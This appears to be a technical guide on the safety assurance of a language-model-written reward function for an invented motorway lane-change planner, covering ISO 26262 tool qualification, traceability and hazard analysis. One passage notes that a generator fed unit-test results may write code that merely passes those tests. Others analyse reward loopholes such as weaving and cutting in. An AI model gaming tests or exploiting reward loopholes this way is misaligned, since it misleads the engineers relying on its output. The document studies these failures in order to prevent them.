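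The most defensible choice is then to classify the reward function as a design specification. The team justifies it against separate safety requirements, tests its code as it would test a software unit, and keeps every version in the development log. No standard requires this classification, and an assessor could reasonably ask for more. Mickle and Nelson trace functional insufficiencies in AI components to data, design or incomplete requirements, and a bad reward function could plausibly fall under any of the three.

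### How ISO 26262 rates a development tool

Clause 11 of ISO 26262's Part 8 covers confidence in software tools. According to itemis' *Tool Qualification (ISO 26262)*, a team must assess every tool by two questions but need not qualify every one. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* applies the clause to a verification tool, which it treats as a black box and rates separately for every use. This approach suits a language model, because an assessor would learn little from the model's internal workings.

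The tool impact rating, TI, records whether a malfunction of the tool could introduce an error into a safety-related element, or fail to detect one. TI1 means that it could not, and TI2 that it could. The tool error detection rating, TD, records how confident the team is that it would prevent or catch the resulting error. TD1 stands for high confidence, TD2 for medium, and TD3 for low or unknown. Together they give the tool confidence level:

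| | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **TI1** | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| **TI2** | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

A tool at TCL1 needs no further qualification. The labels can confuse newcomers because Bagnara calls TCL1 "low confidence", while Siemens' *Clearing the Fog of ISO 26262 Tool Qualification* calls it a high level of confidence. Bagnara is referring to how much confidence is required in the tool itself, and Siemens to the confidence that the tool's errors will be caught. Siemens adds that a tool doesn't "achieve" a level, since the level depends on how a project uses the tool.

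The generator's tool impact rating is TI2, because an error in the reward function it writes can reach the car through the policy. Neither the language model nor the reward function goes into the car, but that doesn't justify TI1. A compiler doesn't go into the car either, but its errors do, through the program it produces. With a TI2 rating, the generator's tool confidence level depends on how likely its errors are to be prevented or detected.

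### Four ways to qualify the generator

At TCL2 or TCL3, the team has to qualify the tool. Clause 11 offers four methods, and how strongly each is recommended depends on the ASIL. TASKING, a supplier of automotive compilers, publishes the ratings, which for TCL3 are as follows.

| Method | ASIL A and B | ASIL C and D | Prospects for a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increased confidence from use | Highly recommended | Recommended | Weak, unless the version stays fixed |
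| Evaluation of the tool's development process | Highly recommended | Recommended | Weak |
| Validation of the tool | Recommended | Highly recommended | Possible for a narrow task |
| Development to a safety standard | Recommended | Highly recommended | Practically none |

In TASKING's table, the stronger recommendations for validation and for development to a safety standard begin only at ASIL D for tools at TCL2. Siemens notes that the 2018 edition no longer highly recommends development to a safety standard for any tool at TCL2, which leaves validation as the main method at ASIL D.

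Confidence from use requires a record of the same tool doing comparable work, including the errors it made. A hosted language model may change or disappear before a project has built that record, and Siemens warns that a new version of any tool requires at least a review of its classification. A team can avoid this by running a model whose weights it holds, as anyone can with the Qwen and Gemma models from the motorway experiments. The team would still need to have written many driving rewards with that model and to know which ones turned out badly.

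The team would need detailed records from the model's developer to evaluate the development process. Developers train general-purpose language models on a very large body of text without any automotive safety requirement, so the team can't credibly claim afterwards that the developer built the model to a safety standard. Siemens also considers development to a standard an indirect method, because auditing a process does not guarantee that people followed it.

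The remaining method is validation, which Bagnara describes as testing the tool against its functional specification for the specific use, in the user's own environment and with the exact production configuration. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) uses this method with a set of test cases and holds that a subset of all possible cases is sufficient. Bagnara puts a proper compiler test suite at tens of thousands of tests. A published language standard determines what a compiler's output should do, but there is no comparable specification for "Write a good reward function for motorway driving".

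The team also cannot test many outputs by training a policy on each. The REvolve search needed about 50 hours for 16 policies, and at that pace a thousand test rewards would take more than four months. Validation becomes feasible if the task is much smaller, such as turning a written description of one reward term into code. The team could then prepare several hundred descriptions with known correct values and count the errors.

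Random output complicates this less than one might expect. The team can often make a model's answers repeatable by fixing the random seed and the software, which helps with record-keeping. But a repeatable answer can still be wrong, and a small change to the prompt can still produce different code. For validation, the team needs to know how often the model is wrong across the prompts the team will use.

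A vendor's certificate can't replace this work. Bagnara calls talk of certified tools a marketing hoax, because a tool qualifies only in the context of its use and the user remains responsible. *A Concept for a Qualifiable (Meta)-Modeling Framework Deployable in Systems and Tools* (2021) makes the same two points and gives an alternative to qualifying the tool, which is to verify what it generates. Bagnara notes that if engineers manually verify a compiler's output, they can relax or drop the qualification requirements on the compiler. For a language model, verifying the output looks like the more promising route.

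### Rating the invented planner's generator twice

Suppose the team has rated the hazard of moving into occupied space at ASIL D. It records the exact model version, prompts, sampling settings and simulator, and defines the model's use as writing the complete reward function, including the weights. The team then lists errors the model could make and asks whether its own checks would catch them. In their paper *ISO 26262*, Slotosch, Wildmoser and colleagues propose a systematic version of this exercise that models the whole tool chain, its potential errors and the counter-measures.

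With weak checks, an engineer confirms that the function runs and reads the names of its terms. The policy then completes 1,000 simulated drives and passes or fails according to the fitness function from the search. With strong checks, an engineer who has not seen the function writes unit tests from the safety requirements, and a reviewer calculates the value of every term over a range of speeds and gaps. A separate test team measures gaps and forced braking in traffic that includes sudden stops, without using the reward.

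| Error in the generated function | Weak checks | Strong checks |
|---|---|---|
| The short-gap limit is 0.1 seconds instead of 1 | Likely to miss it | A unit test with a 29-metre gap at 30 m/s fails |
| The jerk term has the wrong sign and rewards harsh braking | Might notice rough driving | A unit test fails |
| The collision weight is too low to deter a rare, risky manoeuvre | Likely to miss it | Catch it only if the test drives provoke the manoeuvre often enough |

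With a limit of 0.1 seconds, the car could follow four metres behind a lorry at 30 m/s without a penalty. If the simulated lorries always brake gently, the policy may never crash, and the weak checks will pass it. The checks should therefore be rated TD3, which makes the generator TCL3. At ASIL D, the standard then highly recommends validating the generator or developing it to a safety standard. The generator's task is too broad to validate, and the team can't show that it was developed to a safety standard, so the team has no convincing basis for relying on the function.

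The strong checks would reliably find the first two errors, and TD1 would be fair if those were the only ones. The error in the collision weight is harder to detect. If the policy crashes once in 10,000 drives, there is about a 90 per cent chance that a campaign of 1,000 drives will include no crash. Since the rating has to cover every relevant error the tool could make, TD2 is more accurate. The generator is then TCL2, and at ASIL D the team has to qualify it, preferably by validation.

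The team could reach TCL1 by having the generator propose only the form of each term, while engineers set all weights and limits and record their reasons. The generator's remaining errors would be visible in the code, and the strong checks should find them. This would improve the rating more than it would reduce the risk, because an engineer can also choose a collision weight that is too low. At TCL1 the team would not need to qualify the generator, but the rating provides no evidence that the policy is safe.

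The checks also have to run outside the search loop. *Generation and Verification* (2026), which presents a coding assistant for automotive software, argues that a check the agent can skip is not reliable, and it makes its rule checks available as a separate tool for developers. A reward generator's search loop also feeds results back into the prompt. If those results include the unit tests, the model may write code that passes these tests and little else, so the team should hold some of them back.

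According to Bagnara, the Clause 11 process ends with an evaluation report, a qualification report if the tool needs one, and a confirmation review by an independent party.

### ISO/PAS 8800 clause 15 and recent work on language models

ISO/PAS 8800 is about AI on board the vehicle, but its clause 15 also covers the development environment. The clause's title includes AI development frameworks and "software tools used for AI model development", and a program that writes a policy's reward function fits that description. ISO divides the clause into confidence in frameworks, confidence in tools that support the AI safety life cycle, and principles for training and evaluating data-driven models. Mickle and Nelson list it among the normative clauses, so a team claiming conformity can't treat it as optional. Clause 15 therefore weakens the argument that everything outside the car is out of scope.

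None of the clause's headings mentions language models. Validas' *Tool Qualification for High Risk AI Applications* applies the impact, detection and confidence ratings of ISO 26262 to AI toolchains, and a team can rate the language model that wrote its reward function in the same way. The training framework needs a separate rating because an error in the library that adjusts the network could spoil the policy even if the reward function were perfect, and reviewing the reward function would not reveal that error.

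LHP, an automotive engineering consultancy, recommends carrying out the rating explicitly for each AI workflow instead of assuming TCL1. It reports that assessors who use Automotive SPICE, the industry's model for judging development processes, now ask who or what generated an artefact and what evidence supports its correctness. The team can answer these questions for the reward function from the records of the search, if it kept them.

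In *Culture Clashes*, Thomas and Wagner (2026) classify engineering uses of language models by the model's autonomy, its impact and how observable its output is. A reward generator is hard to place in this scheme. It may work through dozens of candidates without a person reading any of them, and it has a large impact on the policy. The code's effect on driving is hard to observe, even though the code itself is easy to inspect. Thomas and Wagner also warn against both relying too much on such tools and rejecting them without good reason.

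Several other groups place the safeguards around the model. *Large Language Models in Code Co-generation for Safe Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) compares six models and puts automatic sanity checks before human review to reduce the reviewers' work. *Exploring the Impact of Large Language Models on Safety-Critical Processes* (2025) applies System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a hazard-analysis method that covers control and interaction as well as component failures. The paper concludes that non-deterministic models need careful human oversight, and proposes validation practices and training for engineers.

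*Formal-Method-Guided Vibe Coding* (2026) treats the language model as a source of drafts, which formal verification tools then accept or reject. It says certification would also require tool qualification, validated requirements, independence and configuration management. Applied to the reward code, the approach could prove that the planner's short-gap term switches on at exactly one second, but not that the policy keeps its distance.

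*An AI-Based Toolchain Vision for Developing Safety Critical and Compliant Systems* makes the most ambitious proposal, which is to use AI tools for all software development under Part 6 of ISO 26262, with very few human interventions. It sets out qualification requirements for these tools but describes the concept as primarily theoretical, without practical implementation experience.

The successor to TR 5469, a series called ISO/IEC TS 22440, may offer more specific guidance. According to BSI, the British standards body, its scope includes using AI to design, develop and verify safety-related functions, which would cover a reward generator directly. According to the project page for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, the comment period on the committee draft of Part 3, which contains examples of application, closed on 11 April 2026. For now, a team has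 to write its own acceptance criteria for the generator and defend them to the assessor.

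## Tracing each reward term to a safety requirement

A team that classifies its reward function as a design specification has to connect it to the safety requirements through traceability, which means recording the links between safety goals, requirements, design elements and tests. Engineers must be able to follow these links down from a safety goal to check that the design addresses it, and up from a design element to find out why it exists.

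### What the standards require

Under clause 6 of ISO 26262 Part 8, each safety requirement needs a reference to its source at the level above, to the requirements or design that implement it at the level below, and to its verification specification.

Clause 9 of ISO/PAS 8800 requires a source and a justification for each AI safety requirement. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, adds that the source can also be an assumption or a critical scenario.

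Justifying a score takes much more work than linking it to a safety requirement. In Hawkins's example, a camera system must locate stop signs to within 1.2 metres and limit both missed signs and false alarms. The engineers turn these requirements into a single accuracy score, which must be at least 0.90. They can easily link the score to the 1.2-metre limit, but to justify the 0.90 threshold they have to calculate distances from the video images and compare them with the score. A reward function poses the same problem because it also combines several aims in one number.

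Neither standard mentions links to reward terms. The closest rule is in clause 11 of ISO/PAS 8800, which requires traceability between dataset requirements and AI safety requirements. According to Mickle and Nelson, dataset requirements must also meet the criteria in clause 6 of ISO 26262 Part 8. A team can apply the traceability rule to reward terms by analogy.

### The invented planner's trace table

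The goals, limits and ASILs in this table are invented, like the planner itself.

| Safety goal | Requirement on the policy | Reward term | Weight | Test of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do not move into space that another vehicle occupies or is about to occupy (ASIL D) | Lane changes cause no collisions | Collision | 50, no derivation | Drives in dense traffic; any collision is a failure |
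| As above | At most one lane change in 10,000 makes the following vehicle brake harder than 3 m/s² | None | None | Measure the following vehicle's braking at every lane change |
| Keep enough distance to stop behind the vehicle ahead (ASIL C) | The gap ahead is at least one second | Short gap | 0.5, no derivation | The vehicle ahead brakes hard just after a lane change |
| Do not brake hard without cause (ASIL B) | A lane change does not make the car itself brake harder than 3 m/s² | Jerk | 0.1, no derivation | Lane changes towards slower traffic |
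| None | Reach the destination in reasonable time | Speed | 1, sets the scale | Journey time |
| None | None | Lane change | 0.2, helps early training | None |

The table shows three faults. First, the lane-change bonus traces to no requirement, whereas the speed term at least traces to a non-safety one. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) found terms in published driving rewards that exist only to help training, and excluded them from its analysis because they express no driving objective. A safety case has to cover such terms because the policy learns from the total reward. The team could delete the bonus or phase it out before training ends. If the team keeps it, they should add a requirement and a test for unnecessary lane changes.

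The requirement to protect the following vehicle has no reward term. If simulated drivers always brake in time, the policy can cut in front of them without causing a collision or incurring a penalty. People can overlook traffic behind too. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) collected 19 driving rules from earlier work, including minimum distances to vehicles ahead, on the left and on the right, but none to vehicles behind, although a separate rule on time to collision covers all vehicles. A run-time guard could meet the requirement instead, so an empty cell isn't always a mistake, but the table should then name the guard.

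The third fault is that no requirement determines the collision weight of 50. *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2016) examines how large the penalty for an accident must be to ensure accident-free driving if every drive without an accident scores between −1 and 1. It puts the hard safety limits in a part of the software that does not learn. Abouelazm and colleagues add that a collision penalty is hard to interpret because its effect depends on the size of the other terms. If the team doubled all the planner's other weights, a penalty of 50 would deter collisions only half as much. Abouelazm and colleagues also point out that neither ISO 26262 nor ISO 21448 defines safety in a way that a reward designer could use.

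What these faults could lead to on the road is a matter for hazard analysis.

The wheeled-robot demonstration by Imrie and colleagues has similar gaps. One requirement limits time in unsafe zones to 20 steps, and another limits the collision probability to 0.1. The reward function subtracts 0.1 for each step in an unsafe zone and 10 for a collision, but neither penalty is derived from these limits. The test result for unsafe zones is an average of 15.94 steps per mission, which doesn't show that every mission stayed within the limit.

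The published formula also contains a sign error. It subtracts penalties that are already negative, so a collision would add 10 points. The robot collided in only about 8 per cent of its tests, so the code probably used the correct sign. Someone who compared the formula with the requirement, rather than just recording a link between them, would notice the error.

### Why these links are weaker than links to ordinary code

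Ordinary code can forbid a lane change into a short gap, but the planner's short-gap term only penalises it. Suppose the car is behind a lorry at 25 m/s and could move into a faster lane, where it would spend two seconds too close to the vehicle ahead. Those two seconds would subtract 1 point from the reward. The lane-change bonus would add 0.2 points, and driving at 30 m/s instead of 25 would add 0.17 points per second, so the gains would outweigh the penalty within five seconds. The table correctly links the term to the one-second requirement, but a policy can still score higher by violating that requirement.

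The simulator, the training algorithm and the random seed also affect the trained policy. The seed sets the network's starting values and the traffic in its training runs, so two runs with identical reward code but different seeds can produce policies that drive differently. Each row should therefore identify the exact policy file the team tested, along with the simulator version, algorithm settings and seed that produced it. The link from the requirement to the test then provides most of the evidence, while the link to the reward term mainly records what the designers intended.

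### Rulebooks

A rulebook ranks rules instead of weighting them. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky et al., 2019) describes how the self-driving company nuTonomy used this approach. Each rule is a function that measures how badly a whole drive violates it, with zero for full compliance. For example, a speed-limit rule could return the time spent above 45 km/h, so a car that has to exceed the limit does so as briefly as possible.

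When the rules are fully ordered, the comparison of two drives starts with the top rule and moves down only if the drives tie. The invented planner could put collisions first, then hard braking by following vehicles, then the gap ahead, then progress. If neither drive had a collision, one that forced another vehicle to brake hard would rank below one that didn't, however much time it saved. The team would have to justify the order, but not a weight of 50.

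Training still needs a number. Veer, Leung and colleagues (2022), in *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles*, calculate weights from the ranks. For rule i out of N, the weight is

a^(N − i + 1), where a is greater than 2

With three rules and a = 2.01, the weights are about 8.1, 4.0 and 2.0. A drive that satisfies only the top rule scores 8.1, more than the 6.1 for satisfying both of the others. (These figures omit a small extra term that separates drives that satisfy the same rules.) Veer and colleagues designed this reward for a planner that compares possible trajectories, and report that it has many local maxima, where an optimiser can get stuck.

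Reinforcement learning adds another difficulty because it maximises an average. A policy that always satisfies the top rule but never the others averages 8.1, while one that breaks the top rule on 1 per cent of drives but always satisfies the others averages 14.1. Training would therefore favour the second policy.

A better formula would not solve this. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that a single reward based only on the current state and action cannot rank all policies by strict priority, except in trivial cases. The same is true of maximising progress while keeping risk below a limit, the form many safety requirements take. A reward can still make one particular policy the best, but training rarely finds exactly that policy, so the ranking of the others matters.

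Strict priority may also be the wrong aim. If staying in lane carries even slightly less collision risk than overtaking, a policy that never changes lane ranks above every policy that does. Constrained training, which Imrie and colleagues mention as an option, suits a safety requirement better. It measures violations with a separate cost function and adjusts the balance between cost and reward during training, so the team can take the cost limit directly from the requirement.

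Driving rewards based on rules often lose part of the ranking of those rules. *Informed Reinforcement Learning for Situation-Aware Traffic Rule Exceptions* (Bogdoll, Qin and colleagues, 2024) ranks avoiding collisions above staying in lane and on the road. When an obstacle blocks the lane, the penalties for leaving the lane or road fall to a tenth of their usual value, while the collision penalty stays the same. An engineer can trace that change to a traffic rule, but Bogdoll and colleagues chose other reward values through a small set of experiments. The reward in *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine Tuning Vision Language Action Models* (2026) averages the scores for all traffic rules that apply to a scene, so good scores on some rules can offset a bad score on another.

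The exact definition of a rule also matters. Chang and colleagues' ranked rules agreed with human preferences between pairs of drives about 81 per cent of the time, which is good given that individual people typically agreed with the group about 84 per cent of the time. But when the researchers changed the correct-side-of-the-road rule to check only the centre of the car instead of its whole outline, 69 of the preferences changed. A trace therefore needs to point to the rule's code as well as its name.

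### Temporal-logic specifications

Temporal logic expresses requirements about sequences of events, using operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". According to *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020), engineers write the structure of a traffic rule as a formula, then give each part a measurable meaning.

*SanDRA* (2025) uses a German rule that a driver must be able to stop safely even if the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly. In words, the formula is "always, if a vehicle is ahead, keep the safe distance". The safe distance is

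d = v²/(2a) − v₀²/(2a₀) + vt

where v and v₀ are the speeds of the car and the vehicle ahead, a and a₀ are their maximum braking rates, and t is the car's reaction time.

The team can use this formula to check the planner's one-second requirement. If both vehicles travel at 30 m/s and brake equally well, and the reaction time is one second, the safe distance is 30 metres, which matches the requirement exactly. But if the vehicle ahead is travelling at 25 m/s and both can brake at 8 m/s², the safe distance is about 47 metres. At 40 metres the car would be too close, although it would meet the requirement and lose no points. So the requirement is linked to its safety goal but not adequately justified.

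A version called signal temporal logic also measures how far a drive is from breaking a formula, or how badly the drive has broken it, and training can use that number as a reward. *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (2026) applies such formulas in a motorway simulator. One requires that, within 85 steps, the car starts a stay of at least 15 steps in the right-hand lane.

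If a team adds several formulas together in one reward, it has to choose weights again. Temporal logic also has a theoretical limit. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) proves that a standard type of learning guarantee is possible only for formulas whose truth is always known after a fixed number of steps. "Keep a safe distance for the next 60 steps" qualifies, but "always keep a safe distance" doesn't, because no finite drive can confirm it.

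### Reward machines

A reward machine gives rewards that depend on what happened earlier in the drive. *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (2025) defines it as a finite-state automaton. At each step, current events determine the machine's next state and the reward.

A reward machine could supply the planner's missing term. It starts in a state called "not clear" and moves to "clear" once the gap to the following vehicle in the next lane has exceeded two seconds for two steps in a row. If the gap shrinks, the machine returns to "not clear". The policy loses 5 points for changing lanes in the "not clear" state and none in the "clear" state. The team can label every transition with the requirement it serves, so a reviewer can see why the policy gained or lost points.

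Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli (2025) explain in *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* that ordinary reward machines can count only up to a fixed limit and cannot handle conditions with parameters, such as one that refers to a particular vehicle. Their method adds memory to remove these limits, but the memory also gives a reviewer more to check.

Engineers can analyse a reward machine before training. *Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2024) ranks safety above progress and progress above comfort, then uses a verification tool to check properties such as whether other rewards can make up for a loss of safety. These checks cover the reward and a model of the vehicle, so the team still has to test the trained policy.

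Language models can also write these machines from plain-language descriptions, as in *ARM-FM* (Creus Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025). In *RM-VLM* (2026), a vision-language model also identifies the events that trigger the machine's transitions. If the model wrongly labels the gap behind as clear, even a correct machine gives the wrong reward, so the safety case needs evidence of how accurate those labels are.

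### The provenance record

The trace table describes the current reward function, and a provenance record explains how it was developed. Hawkins says that a development log should contain the team's decisions and the reasons for them, including why it chose one candidate model over the others. Imrie and colleagues note that candidate policies may have trained on different rewards, so the log must match each policy to the exact version of its reward. For a machine-written reward, most of this material comes from files the search loop leaves behind. The record should cover at least the following:

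| Item | What to keep | What an assessor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Name, exact version, sampling settings | Whether the tool's confidence rating applies to the model the team used |
| Prompts | Full text, including the variable list and feedback from each round | Whether the model received the safety requirements |
| Seeds | Seeds for the language model, simulator and training | How many runs the team made and whether it can repeat them |
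| Rejected candidates | Code and reason for rejection | Whether a safer candidate lost because it was slower |
| Selection scores | Scores for all candidates and the method of scoring | What the chosen candidate did best |
| Human edits | Code before and after, with name, date and reason | Which numbers an engineer chose or approved |

Suppose the record for the invented planner contains an earlier candidate with a collision weight of 200. The policy trained with it never overtook, so the language model reduced the weight to 50 in the next round. The assessor now knows where the number came from, but the reason for the reduction was progress, not safety. The entry "no derivation" has to stay in the trace table until an engineer can justify 50 on safety grounds. If the engineer changes the weight instead, the team has to check every row again, because the new value changes the trade-off with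 every other term.

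## Analysing the hazards of each reward term

The invented planner's trace table has a bonus that serves no requirement, a requirement with no matching reward term, and a collision weight that nobody has derived. In a hazard analysis, the team works out what these faults could cause on the road, and may also find flaws in terms that do trace to a requirement.

### Rating the hazard at vehicle level

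Severity, exposure and controllability describe events in traffic, so a reward term such as a 0.5-point penalty for a short gap has no severity or ASIL. The team therefore first identifies hazardous things the vehicle might do, then looks for reward terms that could lead a policy to do them.

One hazard is that the planner moves the car into space that another vehicle occupies. The team combines this hazard with a driving situation, such as dense motorway traffic at 30 m/s, to get what ISO 26262 calls a hazardous event. The team rates the event's severity S3 because a collision at this speed can kill, its exposure E4 because the car meets dense traffic on most trips, and its controllability C3 because the other driver has less than a second to react. These are the highest ratings on each scale, so the event and its safety goal are ASIL D.

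Engineers can estimate exposure for a manually driven car from statistics on how people drive, but an automated vehicle's exposure depends on its own earlier decisions (Warg, Johansson and colleagues, 2020, *The Quantitative Risk Norm*). A policy that changes lane 20 times a minute gets into far more conflicts than one that changes lane once. The planner's exposure therefore depends partly on its lane-change bonus. This makes the exposure rating less reliable, and the team should check it against the trained policy's actual rate of lane changes.

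Warg and colleagues propose replacing the ratings with a budget. The developer sets a maximum frequency for each class of consequence, from damaged bodywork to deaths, and divides it among types of incident. Each incident type's limit then becomes a safety goal. They offer this as a way of tailoring ISO 26262 to automated driving, so a team that uses it has to justify the change to its assessor. A clear advantage for work on rewards is that a team can compare a limit such as one crash in ten million drives with the reward weights, which it can't do with a rating such as "ASIL D".

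### Guide words

In a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, a team uses guide words such as "no", "more" and "late" to consider how each part of a design might deviate from what the designers intended. According to *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022), each team chooses guide words that suit its subject, and the usual ones are unproven for machine learning. Warg and colleagues also doubt that simple failure modes of this kind are good for finding the hazards of an automated vehicle. Here, though, the team already knows the hazards and uses the guide words to look for their causes.

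Six guide words suit a reward term: missing, too large, too small, wrong sign, wrong condition and awarded repeatedly. There is some evidence for them in rewards written by language models. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) examines reward functions for puzzles in a simulated grid, where a policy has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. One function awarded 0.02 points for every forward step. The policy learned to walk in circles and solved the puzzle only about 5 per cent of the time. In other functions, the language model had made errors about the simulator's interface, such as mixing up the numbers that stand for actions, so a term could award points under the wrong condition. Terms too weak to have any effect were rarer.

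Wang and colleagues found no interface errors once the prompt described the interface completely, so a team can probably prevent some "wrong condition" faults by documenting the simulator's variables properly.

The analysis also needs to cover the size of each term. *Text2Touch* (2025), on a robot hand that turns objects by touch, reports that the scale of machine-written rewards varies so widely that a fixed bonus for success can hamper learning. The planner's collision weight would have the same problem if engineers fixed it and let the generator rescale the other terms.

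The table applies the six guide words to the planner's five terms.

| Guide word | Speed | Lane change | Short gap | Jerk | Collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | The car has little reason to overtake | The policy learns to overtake more slowly | The car cuts in wherever other drivers make room | The car moves towards slow traffic and brakes hard | A crash costs only the reward for the rest of the drive |
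| Too large | Saving time outweighs the risk of a crash | The car weaves between lanes | The car avoids changes it needs to make | The car changes lane to avoid braking | The car never changes lane |
| Too small | The car stays behind lorries | No hazard | The car uses short gaps to save time | As for "missing" | The car takes risks to save seconds |
| Wrong sign | The car picks the slowest lane | The car stays in a lane that is ending | The car follows too closely | The car provokes hard braking | The car causes collisions |
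| Wrong condition | The cap stays at 30 m/s where the speed limit is lower | The bonus covers changes that serve no purpose | The term ignores traffic behind | The penalty also applies to emergency braking | A crash that the car causes between two other vehicles costs nothing |
| Paid repeatedly | Longer drives dilute the crash penalty | The car weaves between lanes | A long queue costs more than a crash | Stop-and-go traffic becomes expensive | Impossible, because a crash ends the drive |

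The function already contains several of these deviations. When the car is travelling at 30 m/s on an empty motorway, the speed term has reached its cap, but each lane change still adds to the score. A car that changes lane every three seconds completes 20 changes in a minute and earns 4 extra points, as much as it would gain by driving 2 m/s faster below the cap. The jerk term covers only forward acceleration, so it doesn't penalise the sideways movement. Weaving is therefore the highest-scoring behaviour on an empty motorway.

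The short-gap penalty is too small to deter a cut-in. If a car moves from behind a lorry at 24 m/s into a lane moving at 30 m/s and spends one second too close to the vehicle ahead, it loses 0.5 points. At the higher speed, it recovers them in 2.5 seconds and gains 12 points over a full minute.

A team that studies the terms one at a time may also miss interactions between them. If the car brakes at 4 m/s² behind slower traffic, it loses 0.4 points for jerk when the braking begins and another 0.4 when it ends. If it instead moves into a short gap in the next lane for a second, it loses 0.5 points but earns the 0.2 bonus, a net loss of 0.3, so it scores better by cutting in than by braking.

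Repeated penalties cause a different problem. In a queue moving at 5 m/s with gaps of less than five metres, the car gains 0.17 points per second for speed and loses 0.5 for the short gap, a net loss of a third of a point every second. A collision would end the drive and stop the loss. In a 60-second queue the car loses 20 points, less than the 50 it would lose in a crash. If the training drives were lengthened to five minutes, the car could lose 100 points in the queue, and crashing would score better than waiting, so the team should record the length of the drive as a safety assumption. Abouelazm and colleagues describe the same effect for a car stuck behind an obstacle, when the reward function penalises time spent waiting.

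### Unsafe control actions and triggering conditions

A guide-word study works through the existing reward terms, so analysts can easily overlook a missing one. The planner has no term for the vehicle behind, and the team knows this only because of the trace table. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) examines the vehicle's control actions instead. Analysts define the losses and hazards, draw the control structure, list the unsafe control actions, work out why each might happen, and write requirements to prevent it.

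The control structure of a trained network is difficult to draw, because nobody can divide the network into parts with separate jobs. In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) divide the journey into phases instead. They trained a simulated delivery drone on its whole mission, then tested it on obstacle avoidance alone. In still air, it got past a single tree on all 20 runs, but it flew closer than the required 0.25 metres. In a wind of 9 m/s, it succeeded on only 55 per cent of runs. They responded by adding wind to the training and changing the reward to penalise flying too close to obstacles. They don't report how the retrained drone performed, so the example gives little evidence of whether the new penalty worked. But the penalty has a documented hazard as its source, unlike the planner's lane-change bonus.

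STPA distinguishes four ways a control action can be unsafe. In the next table, the team applies them to the planner's decision to change lane. The last column gives a triggering condition for each, as ISO 21448 would require.

| Type | Unsafe decision | Possible cause in the reward | Triggering condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not provided | The car stays in a blocked lane | A very large collision weight teaches the policy never to change lane | A broken-down vehicle ahead |
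| Provided | The car pulls out in front of faster traffic | No term covers the vehicle behind | A motorcycle whose rider brakes late |
| Too early or too late | The car moves before the gap has opened | The short-gap penalty is quickly repaid | The vehicle ahead in the new lane brakes hard |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The car completes a change after the gap has closed | The bonus is payable only on completion | Another driver moves into the same gap from the far side |

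The last row is a new finding. The bonus rewards the policy for finishing a manoeuvre that it should abandon. Previously, weaving had seemed to be the only hazard of the bonus.

Under ISO 21448, the functional insufficiency is in the policy, because the policy drives the car, and the flaw in the reward is a cause of it. The team can start with a flaw and look for traffic in which it would matter, or start with a condition such as heavy rain and look for a reward term that covers it. The planner has no term for rain. Each match between a flaw and a condition turns an unknown hazardous scenario into a known one that the team can test. *UniSTPA* (2025) cites an extended form of STPA, by Khastgir and colleagues, that generates SOTIF test scenarios in a similar way.

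The analysis can also cover the development process. In *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023) surveyed 31 studies and found only two that modelled development as well as operation. In their own analysis of an emergency braking system trained by reinforcement learning, they treat the developer's design of the reward function as a control action and "incomplete reward function design" as an unsafe control action. They concede that the extended analysis takes longer and is more complex.

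For a machine-written reward, the control structure should also include the generator. Engineers influence it through prompts, it influences the policy through the reward code, and it receives the training results as feedback. The planner's provenance record shows an unsafe control action in which the generator cut the collision weight from 200 to 50 because the policy never overtook. If the feedback had included an estimate of crash risk at the new weight, someone might have questioned the change.

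### Eight sanity checks

Knox and colleagues devised eight checks for a driving reward, most of which an engineer can do without training a policy. Failing any of the first five means the function has a fault, while failing any of the last three is a warning. The right-hand column applies them to the invented planner.

| Check | What counts as failure | Invented planner |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe shaping | The reward steers behaviour instead of measuring outcomes, without a method known to be safe | Fails: lane-change bonus |
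| 2. Preference order | The reward ranks two drives differently from the way people would | Fails for late crashes |
| 3. Indifference point | The reward tolerates more risk than people would | Fails: 15 crashes in 100 drives |
| 4. Learnable loophole | Trained policies show unwanted behaviour that the reward encourages | Probably fails: weaving |
| 5. Missing attribute | The reward ignores an outcome that matters | Fails: braking by the vehicle behind |
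| 6. Redundant attributes | Two terms measure the same outcome | No obvious overlap |
| 7. Trial-and-error design | Someone tuned the reward to improve the trained policies | Warning: the search loop does this |
| 8. Incomplete description | The reward, discount factor, step length or end conditions are missing | Passes |

For the second check, Knox and colleagues compare a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. The planner's function ranks the two correctly, giving −20 for the crash and 0 for the parked car. But a car that drives at 30 m/s and crashes after 55 seconds earns 55 − 50 = 5 points, more than the parked car. A team should therefore repeat the check with several crash times.

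The fourth check normally requires a trained policy, but the team can do part of it on paper. Knox and colleagues suggest taking a drive that contains the unwanted behaviour, changing it just enough to remove that behaviour, and comparing the two returns. On the empty motorway, the weaving drive has a return of 64 and the steady drive has a return of 60, so the reward function probably has a loophole.

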